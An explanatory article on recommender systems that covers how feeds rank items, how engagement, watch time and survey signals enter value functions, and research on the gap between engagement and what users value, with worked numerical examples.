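# Engagement, satisfaction and meaningful social interaction as training signals in recommender systems

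## How a feed ranks items and where a metric can enter

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a large stock of posts, videos or products, and puts them in order. Facebook's Feed, the For You pages of TikTok and X, and YouTube's home page are recommender systems. Their designers would like to show people things they value, but companies cannot observe value directly. They can observe actions, such as watching a video for forty seconds, pressing a heart, writing a comment, answering a survey question or opening the app again the next morning. Engineers therefore train and tune these systems on proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for value.

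Engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item (clicks, likes, comments, shares, time spent watching), has been the dominant proxy for about a decade. Critics blame it for clickbait and for feeds that people scroll through without much liking them, and companies have at various times added survey answers, interactions between friends and measures of content quality. A recommender has to optimise some metric, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, so anyone who wants to remove engagement has to propose a replacement. The right replacement depends partly on how the feed works, because a metric can enter at several points and has a different function at each.

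### From billions of items to one screen

Instagram's Explore page shows people posts they did not go looking for. It can draw on billions of posts, too many to run a good prediction model on while the user waits. Meta (2023) described its solution as a funnel, in which fast, rough methods cut the pool down and slower, more accurate ones order what remains. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together much the same design for the other large platforms from company posts, staff papers, journalism and leaks.

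Moderation usually comes first. Automated filters take out items that break the platform's rules, or mark them for demotion later.

Retrieval, or candidate generation, then fetches items that might interest the user. Google says this stage narrows YouTube's billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Instagram's Explore does part of this work with a pair of neural networks called "two towers". One turns facts about the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Engineers train the pair so that a user's list lies close to the lists of posts the user engaged with. Because the towers work separately, Instagram can compute the posts' lists ahead of time and only has to look up the nearest ones when a request comes in. The separation also means that neither tower can use the user's history with a particular post or its author, which Meta's engineers consider usually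 the most powerful information.

Past likes and similar actions determine which posts count as close, so engagement affects the feed before ranking begins. A survey score or quality bonus applied later cannot help a post that retrieval did not fetch.

Two rankers follow, the first of which is a light model that narrows thousands of candidates to about a hundred. Engineers train it to predict which items the second, heavier model would rank highest, so it indirectly inherits that model's criteria. The heavy model is a multi-task network, a single network with many outputs. Each output is the probability that this user will take a particular action on this post.

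Companies differ in how many actions they predict. X (2026) lists fifteen for its For You feed, from likes, replies, reposts and time spent on a post to muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta says Facebook's Feed uses over 100 prediction models. Some predict what happens after the user acts, such as how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it, or whether a response will encourage a Page's administrator to post more. One estimates whether the user would find the post "worth your time", which Facebook also asks about in surveys. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check only parts of them. X has published only some of its code, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that this brings much clarity.

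### The value function

A list of probabilities does not yet order anything. The value function (some platforms say "value model" or "scoring function") turns the list into one number per item. In its usual form it multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

On Explore, the formula adds the weighted probabilities of a click and a like, and subtracts the weighted probability that the user will ask to see less of this kind of post. X also gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting.

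In a hypothetical example of how weights affect ranking, a system must choose between two posts for one user. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, and give a satisfied answer to a survey question. Likes have weight 1, comments have weight 10, and satisfaction has weight w, which the engineers have not yet chosen.

| | pLike | pComment | pSatisfied | Score |
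|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.4w |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.18 + 0.6w |

When w is zero, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.30 to B's 0.18. The scores are equal when 0.2w = 0.12, or w = 0.6, and B ranks higher for any larger value. Most of A's lead comes from comments. If the engineers cut the comment weight from 10 to 1, B overtakes A once w passes 0.15.

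The size of a weight is thus a poor guide to its influence. At w = 0.6, the comment weight is almost seventeen times the satisfaction weight, yet comments separate the two posts by 0.10 and satisfaction by 0.12. Comments are rare, so even a large weight multiplies a very small difference. Readers of a published list of weights therefore also need the typical probabilities to judge how much each signal matters.

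According to Thorburn and colleagues, no real platform optimises for engagement alone; value functions also contain terms such as the probability that a post is low-quality news or comes from an ad farm. The core of the formula is typically linear, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms, or weights that shift with the context.

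Nor is a sum the only possible form. Instagram (2020) described a value function that multiplies:

value = P(like)^a × (1 − P(not interested))^b

Here a and b are the weights. In a sum, a high enough predicted chance of a like can outweigh a high predicted chance of "not interested", but in the product, the value falls towards zero as the predicted chance of "not interested" approaches one, however likely the user is to press like. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a neural network to predict that value for new items. Engineers still choose the weights in such a system, but they do so when they label the training data.

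Someone has to choose the weights in the ranking formula. For Explore, Meta's engineers choose one metric to raise and limit how far certain others, called guardrails, may fall. An automated search (Bayesian optimisation) then tests different weights on live users, sometimes for more than a month. A quicker method uses past data to estimate how changes in offline measurements translate into changes in user behaviour, and does most of the search offline. Thorburn and colleagues add that some companies choose weights to raise a metric that is not in the formula, such as retention. Weights also go out of date. For example, if designers enlarge the like button, more people press it, and a like becomes weaker evidence that someone valued the post.

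Re-ranking is the last step. This kind of value function scores each item by itself, and X isolates the candidates from one another so that a post's score does not depend on which others are in the batch. Ten versions of the same news story could therefore take the top ten places. To limit this repetition, X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and Instagram can forbid two posts by one author in a row. Explore may also filter out or demote potentially harmful items at this stage, so a quality score can affect the feed without being part of the value function. Facebook adds recommended posts and advertisements last.

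### What pressure does to a proxy

A ranker picks the few highest-scoring items from thousands of candidates. Such severe selection can make a proxy diverge from what it is meant to measure. This effect is associated with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) expresses the intended goal G as M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between them. A video can reach a very high M because people value it or because the metric overstates its value. Optimisation means keeping only items with M above some threshold m, and raising m. Whether this helps depends on how ξ behaves at the extremes. If M remains informative there, raising m continues to improve G. In the strong form of the law, raising m lowers the expected value of G, so the system serves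 its users worse as its measured performance improves.

Clickbait is the standard example of clicks diverging from satisfaction. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on proxy metrics in online experiments, also uses the example of a misleading headline that raises the click rate and lowers satisfaction. Clicks may track interest well among ordinary posts, but the mismatch is concentrated at the top of the list, which is the part people see. Creators can make it worse because they notice what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. Most research on Goodhart effects in machine learning concerns models that exploit their own reward, whereas *CHASE* (2026) examines cases like this one, where outsiders rework their content to suit a fixed evaluator.

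Every proxy has a discrepancy term, including survey answers and quality scores. Optimizing a ranker for those as heavily as platforms have optimized for clicks would reveal how large the term is.

### Six classes of metric

Cunningham and colleagues sorted platforms' metrics into six classes. The last column below adds what each metric belongs to, which largely determines where it can enter the ranking process.

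| Class | Definition | Examples | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The active choice to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions | A user |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time | A user and an item |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, whoever the viewer is, with a clear good or bad direction | Informativeness, toxicity or spam score | An item |
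| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" | A user and an item |
| User-level survey | An answer about overall experience or attitudes | Satisfaction with the platform, well-being | A user |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see in future | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" | A user and a topic, account or item |

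The paper classes a like as engagement rather than a control, even though it tells the system something about the user's taste, because other people can see it and it does not directly change the feed. "See more" and "see less" can be either survey options or controls, depending on who starts the exchange. A company shows a survey to a small random sample of users and posts, while a control is always available for anyone to use. Controls and engagement therefore overrepresent people who press buttons a lot, and users can game both. A random survey largely avoids these problems but collects very few answers.

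The value function takes a number for each user and item. For engagement, this is a prediction of how the user will respond to the item. Item-level surveys can also supply one, once a model has learned to estimate the missing answers. A quality metric gives an item the same score for every viewer. Controls can enter as predictions of whether the user will use them, as "see less" does on Explore. Retention and user-level surveys are harder to include. A person who returns on Tuesday saw perhaps two hundred posts on Monday, and the record of the return doesn't show which of them contributed. Such metrics usually affect ranking indirectly, through the choice of weights and decisions about which version of the system to keep.

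The classification and much of the evidence that researchers now cite about signals other than engagement came from a one-day workshop. Eighteen people took part, from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers drafted 20 propositions in advance, and the group spent eight hours discussing and refining them and looking for consensus. The organisers then made the editorial decisions about the published text. The discussion was off the record. Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's authors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that the paper cannot name the platforms behind particular statements, and that in some sense it documents conventional wisdom.

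Conventional wisdom among these people is valuable because they had seen the results of experiments that companies do not publish and academics cannot run. A finding shared by several competing firms is also unlikely to be specific to one product. But claims such as "one platform reported" come without a name, date or sample size, so outsiders cannot check them. The paper lists public evidence separately under most propositions, which helps, but much of it comes from Facebook, because Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal documents in 2021 and no comparable leak exists for the others. The authors also say at the outset that they see much unrealised potential in non-engagement signals, though they did record discouraging results, such as how rarely a ranking change has a detectable effect on user satisfaction. These limitations matter little for definitions, but a leaked or published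 number is more trustworthy than agreement among these people when the claim is about what works.

### Four levels of objective

The same paper separates four senses in which a company can be said to maximise something.

| Level | What the metric does | Typical metrics | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | Serves as the aggregate target for the company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Ongoing |
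| Team goal ("holdback") | Measures a team's combined changes against a holdout | Change in impressions, daily users, quality | 6 to 12 months |
| Launch decision | Informs whether one new feature goes live | Change in clicks, impressions, quality | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Value function | Orders the items in each feed | Predicted click, predicted quality | Every request |

Companies decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current system or the changed one and compares the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so if they differ by more than chance would explain, the company can attribute the difference to the change.

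A holdout works on the same principle over a longer period. The company exempts a random group from everything new for months and then compares it with everyone else. This catches effects that a two-week test misses, such as a novelty that wears off, an irritation that builds slowly, or ten launches that each looked good but together add up to little. Short-term and long-term results can even point in opposite directions. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active than others after a month and less active after two years. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix how hard it is to persuade colleagues to accept a change that hurts their current metrics for a benefit two years away. Moehring and colleagues want regulators to require holdouts of at least 12 months, with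 published results and independent audits.

Both methods usually compare groups of viewers, so they miss ranking's effect on what creators make. If a new formula leads creators to make angrier videos, those videos reach both the treated and control groups, and the comparison shows no difference.

A claim that a platform "maximises" some metric means little unless the speaker specifies the level. Moehring and colleagues list retention and time spent as TikTok's two key metrics, and say that its recommender predicts likes, comments and watching. One critic could accurately report that TikTok maximises retention and another that it ranks by likes and watch time, because they are describing different levels of the company. Similarly, a company can truthfully announce that it has added satisfaction to the value function that ranks its feed, without changing how it makes launch decisions.

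The invented posts show how much that last possibility matters. Suppose the satisfaction weight w is 0.5, so the user sees post A, which scores 0.50 to post B's 0.48. A team proposes raising w to 0.7, which puts post B ahead by 0.60 to 0.58. For this user, the chance of a satisfied answer rises from 40 to 60 percent, the chance of a like drops by a fifth and the chance of a comment halves. If the team judges the launch by survey answers, it makes the change. If it judges the launch by comments, or uses comments as a guardrail with a tight limit, it withdraws the proposal after two weeks, and nobody learns whether the user would have come back more often over the following year. The satisfaction weight stays at 0.5, so the team has in effect used comments to set it.

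## Engagement and its gap from what users value

The actions that companies count as engagement differ in effort and in what people mean by them. A click takes almost no effort, and the user makes it before seeing the item, so it mostly shows that the title and thumbnail looked promising. Watch time accumulates until the viewer acts to stop it. A like takes a deliberate tap. People who share a post attach their name to it, and people who save one presumably plan to return to it. A comment usually takes the most effort, but it can express delight or disgust, and a ranker that only predicts whether a user will comment treats the two alike.

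Even deliberate actions are ambiguous. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that Twitter users sometimes press the like button to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Users' habits also differ. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the system gives little weight to shares from a person who shares everything, even videos they rate one or two stars.

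### From clicks to watch time at YouTube

When YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and put the most popular on a single "Trending" page. It later personalized its recommendations, treating clicks as strong evidence of interest. By 2011 its engineers had learned that people often clicked on a video without watching much of it. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on several promising thumbnails and each time finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. A system trained on clicks would treat each of those clicks as evidence that the fan wanted the video.

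Uploaders exploited this weakness. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow discussed the "Reply Girls", who had gamed the old system with irrelevant videos. He compared the old system to a camera salesman who recommends whatever most people buy, and ranking by watch time to a shop whose customers report back on how much they liked the camera. The comparison overstates what watch time measures, which is how long people watched rather than how much they liked the video.

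YouTube made the change in mid-March 2012. Views fell by about 20 percent in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), and YouTube also reported an immediate 20 percent drop. The company kept the change because it believed that viewers were getting more value. Such a drop would be expected if many of the earlier views had been false starts. But YouTube published no measure of satisfaction from before and after, so the figure shows how strongly the choice of proxy affected the feed, but not how much viewers gained.

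Growth was also a motive. In a post to creators that September, YouTube (2012) observed that people watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day. Some creators reacted by making longer videos. YouTube told them this would not necessarily increase watch time, because a longer video has to hold people's attention for longer.

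### How a model learns watch time

To rank by watch time, a system has to predict how long a user will watch a video if it appears on the screen. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) describes how Google's engineers made this prediction with weighted logistic regression, a small change to the standard technique for predicting clicks.

Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome. It learns from past impressions, or occasions when a video was shown to a user, and finds the p that makes the recorded clicks and non-clicks most likely. The weighted version makes some examples count more than others. In *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, an impression without a click has a weight of 1, and one with a click has a weight equal to its watch time.

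Suppose that N similar impressions led to k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Training then looks for the p that maximises

(T₁ + … + Tₖ) × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

The maximum lies where the derivative is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The left side is the odds. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by N turns this into

odds = E(T) / (1 − click rate)

where E(T) is the average watch time per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero seconds. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) puts YouTube's click rate at around 0.01, so the odds exceed the expected watch time by only about 1 percent. Logistic regression produces the logarithm of the odds, and exponentiating it gives a score that is very nearly a number of seconds.

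In a hypothetical example, a misleading video gets 30 clicks from 1,000 impressions and an honest one gets 10. A model that predicts clicks scores the misleading video three times as high. But viewers who click watch the misleading video for 20 seconds on average and the honest one for 200. Weighting each click by its watch time gives odds of 600/970, or 0.62, for the misleading video and 2,000/990, or 2.02, for the honest one, which ranks the honest video higher. These odds are close to the true averages of 0.60 and 2.00 seconds watched per impression.

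The approximation depends on clicks being rare. *CREAD* (2024), a paper on predicting watch time, notes that the approximation does not suit short-video apps, where videos play automatically. If 900 of a video's 1,000 impressions count as views and last 10 seconds each, its average watch time is 9 seconds per impression, but its odds are 9,000/100, or 90. If another video gets 500 views of 30 seconds each from 1,000 impressions, its average is 15 seconds but its odds are only 15,000/500, or 30, so the model would wrongly rank it below the first.

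Even a perfect prediction of watch time would not measure interest alone, because watch time also depends on a video's length and includes time spent by uninterested viewers. Someone may watch all of a 15-second clip they love, then spend 40 seconds on a ten-minute video before deciding it is dull. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) splits watch time into the time that interested viewers spend on a video of a given length and the time that uninterested viewers spend on it. *Deconfounding Duration Bias* groups videos of similar duration, which addresses the effect of length but not the time spent by uninterested viewers.

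In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of unwanted watching they call tolerance, in which a person starts an item out of curiosity, realises that it is not interesting, and carries on anyway. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents described it as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. They then ran A/B tests on a video platform with millions of users, changing the recommender so that it no longer treated signs of tolerance as ordinary interest. In the best of several deployments, the share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67 percent. Return visits are also only a proxy for what users value, but the experiment does show that some of the engagement in the training data was working against the platform's own interest.

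### When more engagement means less value

Economists use the term revealed preference for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this assumption would mislead even a platform that aimed only to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

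Their model gives each user two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other is reflective, decides whether to open the app at all, and defines what counts as value. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each of these has value v and costs W, the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the person leaves unless the latest item grabs the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. The authors call p "moreishness". It adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Hence:

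average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away. The table below applies the formulas to invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
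| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform can lengthen sessions from five items to nine by holding people's interest for longer, which raises their net value from 10 to 18, or by making the content more moreish, which cuts it to 6. An A/B test that measures session length would show the same improvement for both changes. If the platform kept making the content more moreish, sessions would lengthen until the user abruptly quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user a net value of exactly zero. They suggest this could explain why people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

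The authors also derive general conditions for the gap. Whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, the engaging content must either be more moreish, or keep the reflective self interested for longer while giving it less value per item. Conversely, maximising engagement is nearly harmless if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. If p never exceeds α, and v always lies within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

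2β × (session length with the most valuable content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a session of five items, that is about 1.2 out of a net value of roughly 10.

In the model, some moreishness helps the user when exciting content is also more valuable to the reflective self, but beyond a certain point, more of it hurts. A platform can look for that point by comparing survey answers with session lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, that suggests the content is both valuable and too moreish.

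These theorems describe a hypothetical user, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p or q for any real platform. They also assume that people can predict how a visit will turn out, but people sometimes open an app for five minutes and stay for an hour. The model is useful because it shows what would have to be true of the content before longer sessions could count as evidence of value.

### Enrichment and temptation

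Kleinberg and colleagues' model concerns how long people stay, while *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) examines which item they choose. One of the three researchers ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

In their model every item has an enrichment u, which is its real worth to the person, and a temptation t, its immediate appeal. People pick the option with the highest choice score:

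choice score = λu + (1 − λ)t

λ is the weight that a person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something outside the platform. Here is an invented example for someone with λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Online gambling, off the platform | 0 | 6 | 4.50 |

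If a recommender offers only the documentary, the most enriching item, this person gambles instead and gets an enrichment of zero. A recommender that ranks by likely clicks offers the cat video, which gives an enrichment of 1. The popular science video gives 5, as long as the cat video does not appear beside it. Adding an option can therefore do harm, which is impossible in a model where people always choose what is best for them.

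Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest value of

P(chosen) × u(item) + P(not chosen) × u(outside option)

The answer therefore depends on what the person would otherwise do. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with enrichment 9 and temptation 1, its choice score is 3, and the student would choose any of the three videos over it. The platform would serve this student best by offering nothing, or something too dull to draw them away from revising.

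The evidence for this method comes from simulation. With 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, it produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the outside options were worse than the platform's content, because it kept users away from those options. The authors also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but had to simulate the clicks and assume that temptation never affected a rating. The artificial users follow the model by construction, so the results show only that the method works if real people behave as the model assumes. The authors say that it suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

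### A binge, an angry reply and a quick answer

Goodrow regrets staying up late to watch random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Both models were built to explain this kind of behaviour. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the videos were moreish enough to keep him watching after his reflective self was ready to stop. In Anwar and colleagues' model, each new video was more tempting than sleep but less enriching. As a remedy, Kleinberg and colleagues consider inserting breaks into the feed, which would shorten sessions of moreish content and have little effect on others. Anwar and colleagues would instead change which videos the person sees. YouTube later added a survey-based measure, valued watchtime, partly because of such regretted viewing.

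Angry replies are harder for both models to explain, because both treat engagement as consumption and cannot represent an action that expresses disapproval. An infuriating post may well be moreish or tempting, and the models apply to that extent. But someone who calmly corrects a false claim may be doing exactly what their reflective self wants and still wish to see fewer such claims. The error is then in how the ranker interprets the reply, and it would remain even if everyone had perfect self-control.

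*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different actions match people's stated values. The researchers asked American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. For each kind of action, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Reposts matched people's own values fairly well, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes matched somewhat less well, at 0.25 and 0.22, and the figures for replies were −0.07 and 0.06. Yet X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The reply figures are tentative because the researchers recorded only 961 engagement events with value labels,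 from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 percent of events.

The last case is a person who wants to unblock a sink and finds a 40-second video that explains how. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example, a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have been enough. Suppose the short video has value 6 and fully satisfies the viewer, so the session ends after one item with a net value of 5. A series of five items with a value of 1.8 each has a net value of 4. The series produces five times as much engagement but leaves the viewer worse off, even though no impulsive self was involved. Anwar and colleagues' model adds little here because it counts choices rather than minutes, so the short video would count as a choice like any other.

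YouTube's switch to watch time fixed the problem of misleading thumbnails but penalized concise videos. Its 2016 formula scores videos by expected watch time per impression. If 2 percent of people click on a 40-second video and watch all of it, the video scores 0.8 seconds. A ten-minute video that attracts half as many clicks, and that people abandon halfway through, scores 3 seconds.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

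For years the evidence that engagement ranking favours hostile content was mostly correlational. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter, linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement, but it could not determine how much the platforms' algorithms contributed, since people may simply follow angry accounts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter to separate engagement from what users value in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person did not see them yet. The researchers also fetched the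 ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order: what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it attacked their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

The effects below compare the engagement-based timeline with the chronological one. They are in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to the usual variation between tweets.

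| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Hostility to the reader's or author's political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of own opponents after reading | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers asked about hostility and opponents only for tweets that a participant had marked as political. The blank cells are combinations missing from the main results.

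Engagement ranking showed people angrier tweets than a plain list of tweets from the accounts they followed. People liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but liked the political ones less. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the engagement-based timeline makes people spend more time on the platform, so for political content, the timeline that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred.

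The team also simulated a third timeline from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see more like it, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. Hostility fell mostly because the new timeline removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility a great deal without showing people more from their own side.

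The simulation drew on only twenty tweets per person, half of which engagement ranking had already picked. A platform could search far more posts to find civil ones by political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit captured one moment, so it cannot show lasting changes in attitude. Longer experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

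Epstein and colleagues later found a related gap on X, using feeds collected from 715 people in September and October 2024. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm favoured when choosing among those posts correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The partisan difference therefore looks more robust than the claim that X's ranking works against everyone's values. The researchers suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and then receive more of them, but they did not test this causally.

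### Stated preferences have biases too

Defenders of engagement can argue that people's stated preferences are no more reliable than their behaviour. The re-ranked Twitter timeline supports this argument, because participants who were asked to reflect wanted to see fewer political opponents and tolerated attacks on them. Milli and colleagues conclude that favouring one's own political side, which others had attributed to quick, automatic reactions, may be partly a considered preference. They contrast their result with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The direction of the bias appears to depend on the kind of group.

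People also overstate their interest in worthy things. Anwar and colleagues cite research on the DVD rental service Quickflix showing that the films customers queued differed from those they watched first. Temptation can affect ratings too. Anwar and colleagues model a rating as a mixture of enrichment and temptation, and assume only that people give more weight to enrichment when rating than when choosing. YouTube raises a different objection, that a viewer may be entirely satisfied with a video the company does not want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat.

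These objections weaken the case for entirely replacing engagement with survey answers, but they are a much weaker defense of engagement, because the two kinds of evidence have different faults. A considered answer corrects for impulse and misread replies, but not for political bias or false beliefs. Such answers are also scarce, which makes them hard to rely on in practice.

### Inferring value from a rare signal

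Milli, Belli and Hardt developed a way to use one rare signal to interpret the common ones. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which equals 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise, and estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. This requires an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value they assume. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that users never press it for an item they value.

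In a simplified example with invented numbers, users value half of all notifications. They reply to 10 in every 1,000 notifications overall, but to only 2 in every 1,000 of those on which they press "See less often". Notifications in that group all have V = 0, so 2 per 1,000 is an estimate of the reply rate for all unvalued notifications. The rate for valued ones must then be 18 per 1,000, because the average of 2 and 18 is 10. Of every 20 replies, 18 go to valued notifications, so a reply raises the probability that the user values the notification from 50 to 90 percent.

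This shortcut fails when people need to inspect an item before rejecting it. If they open 10 percent of all notifications but 30 percent of those on which they press the button, the same calculation gives valued notifications an impossible opening rate of −10 percent. Milli, Belli and Hardt had this problem with their simplest model, where almost every estimate was negative. They solved it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. The network includes arrows from clicking and opening to the button, so the calculation accounts for people pressing the button more often after looking at the tweet.

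They fitted the network to three days of data on Twitter's algorithmic notifications, covering millions of users. A click raised the estimated probability of value from 0.50 to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77, following a link to 0.84, and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 0.95. The estimate also depended on how behaviours were combined. After a long spell of activity in the app, it was 0.91 if the user had entered through the notification, but only 0.64 if the user had clicked on it while already in the app. A weighted sum of separate behaviours cannot express that difference. Engineers can also re-estimate the figures when habits change, for instance after videos start to play automatically.

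The estimates rest on strong assumptions. To calculate them, the researchers compared notifications Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They checked whether the resulting order of behaviours looked sensible, but did not rank anyone's notifications by estimated value and ask whether the person was happier.

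The figure for replies shows why such a test matters. The model estimated a 0.93 probability that a user values a notification after replying to it, well above its estimate for a click, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X had almost no relation to people's stated values. One study covers notifications and the other a feed, and general values are not the same as wanting to see a particular tweet. But the anchor may also miss some of what users don't value. People who enjoy an argument, or feel obliged to answer a post that angers them, have little reason to press "See less often" on it. If they rarely press it, the method will treat posts that anger them as posts they value.

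## Satisfaction surveys and how they become a ranking signal

A viewer who never presses "See less often" may still say, if asked, that a post wasted their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues documented already used surveys about individual items. Surveys can also clarify ambiguous actions. When someone likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, the like doesn't show whether they like the awards, the artist or her dress, but the platform could ask them.

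A survey answer gives one person's opinion of one item they have already seen, so a company cannot use it directly to rank a feed. The company has to decide whom to survey and what to ask, correct for people who don't respond, and train a survey prediction model to estimate the missing answers. It then has to incorporate these estimates into the ranking.

### Whom to ask, and about which videos

Random sampling stops the most active users from dominating the answers, but the company still has to decide which views can trigger a question. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks only after someone has watched a video for at least seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge it (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

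By contrast, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, in *Retentive Relevance*, placed questions at random throughout a video feed, including after videos that the viewer had skipped. They wanted answers about bad recommendations as well as good ones.

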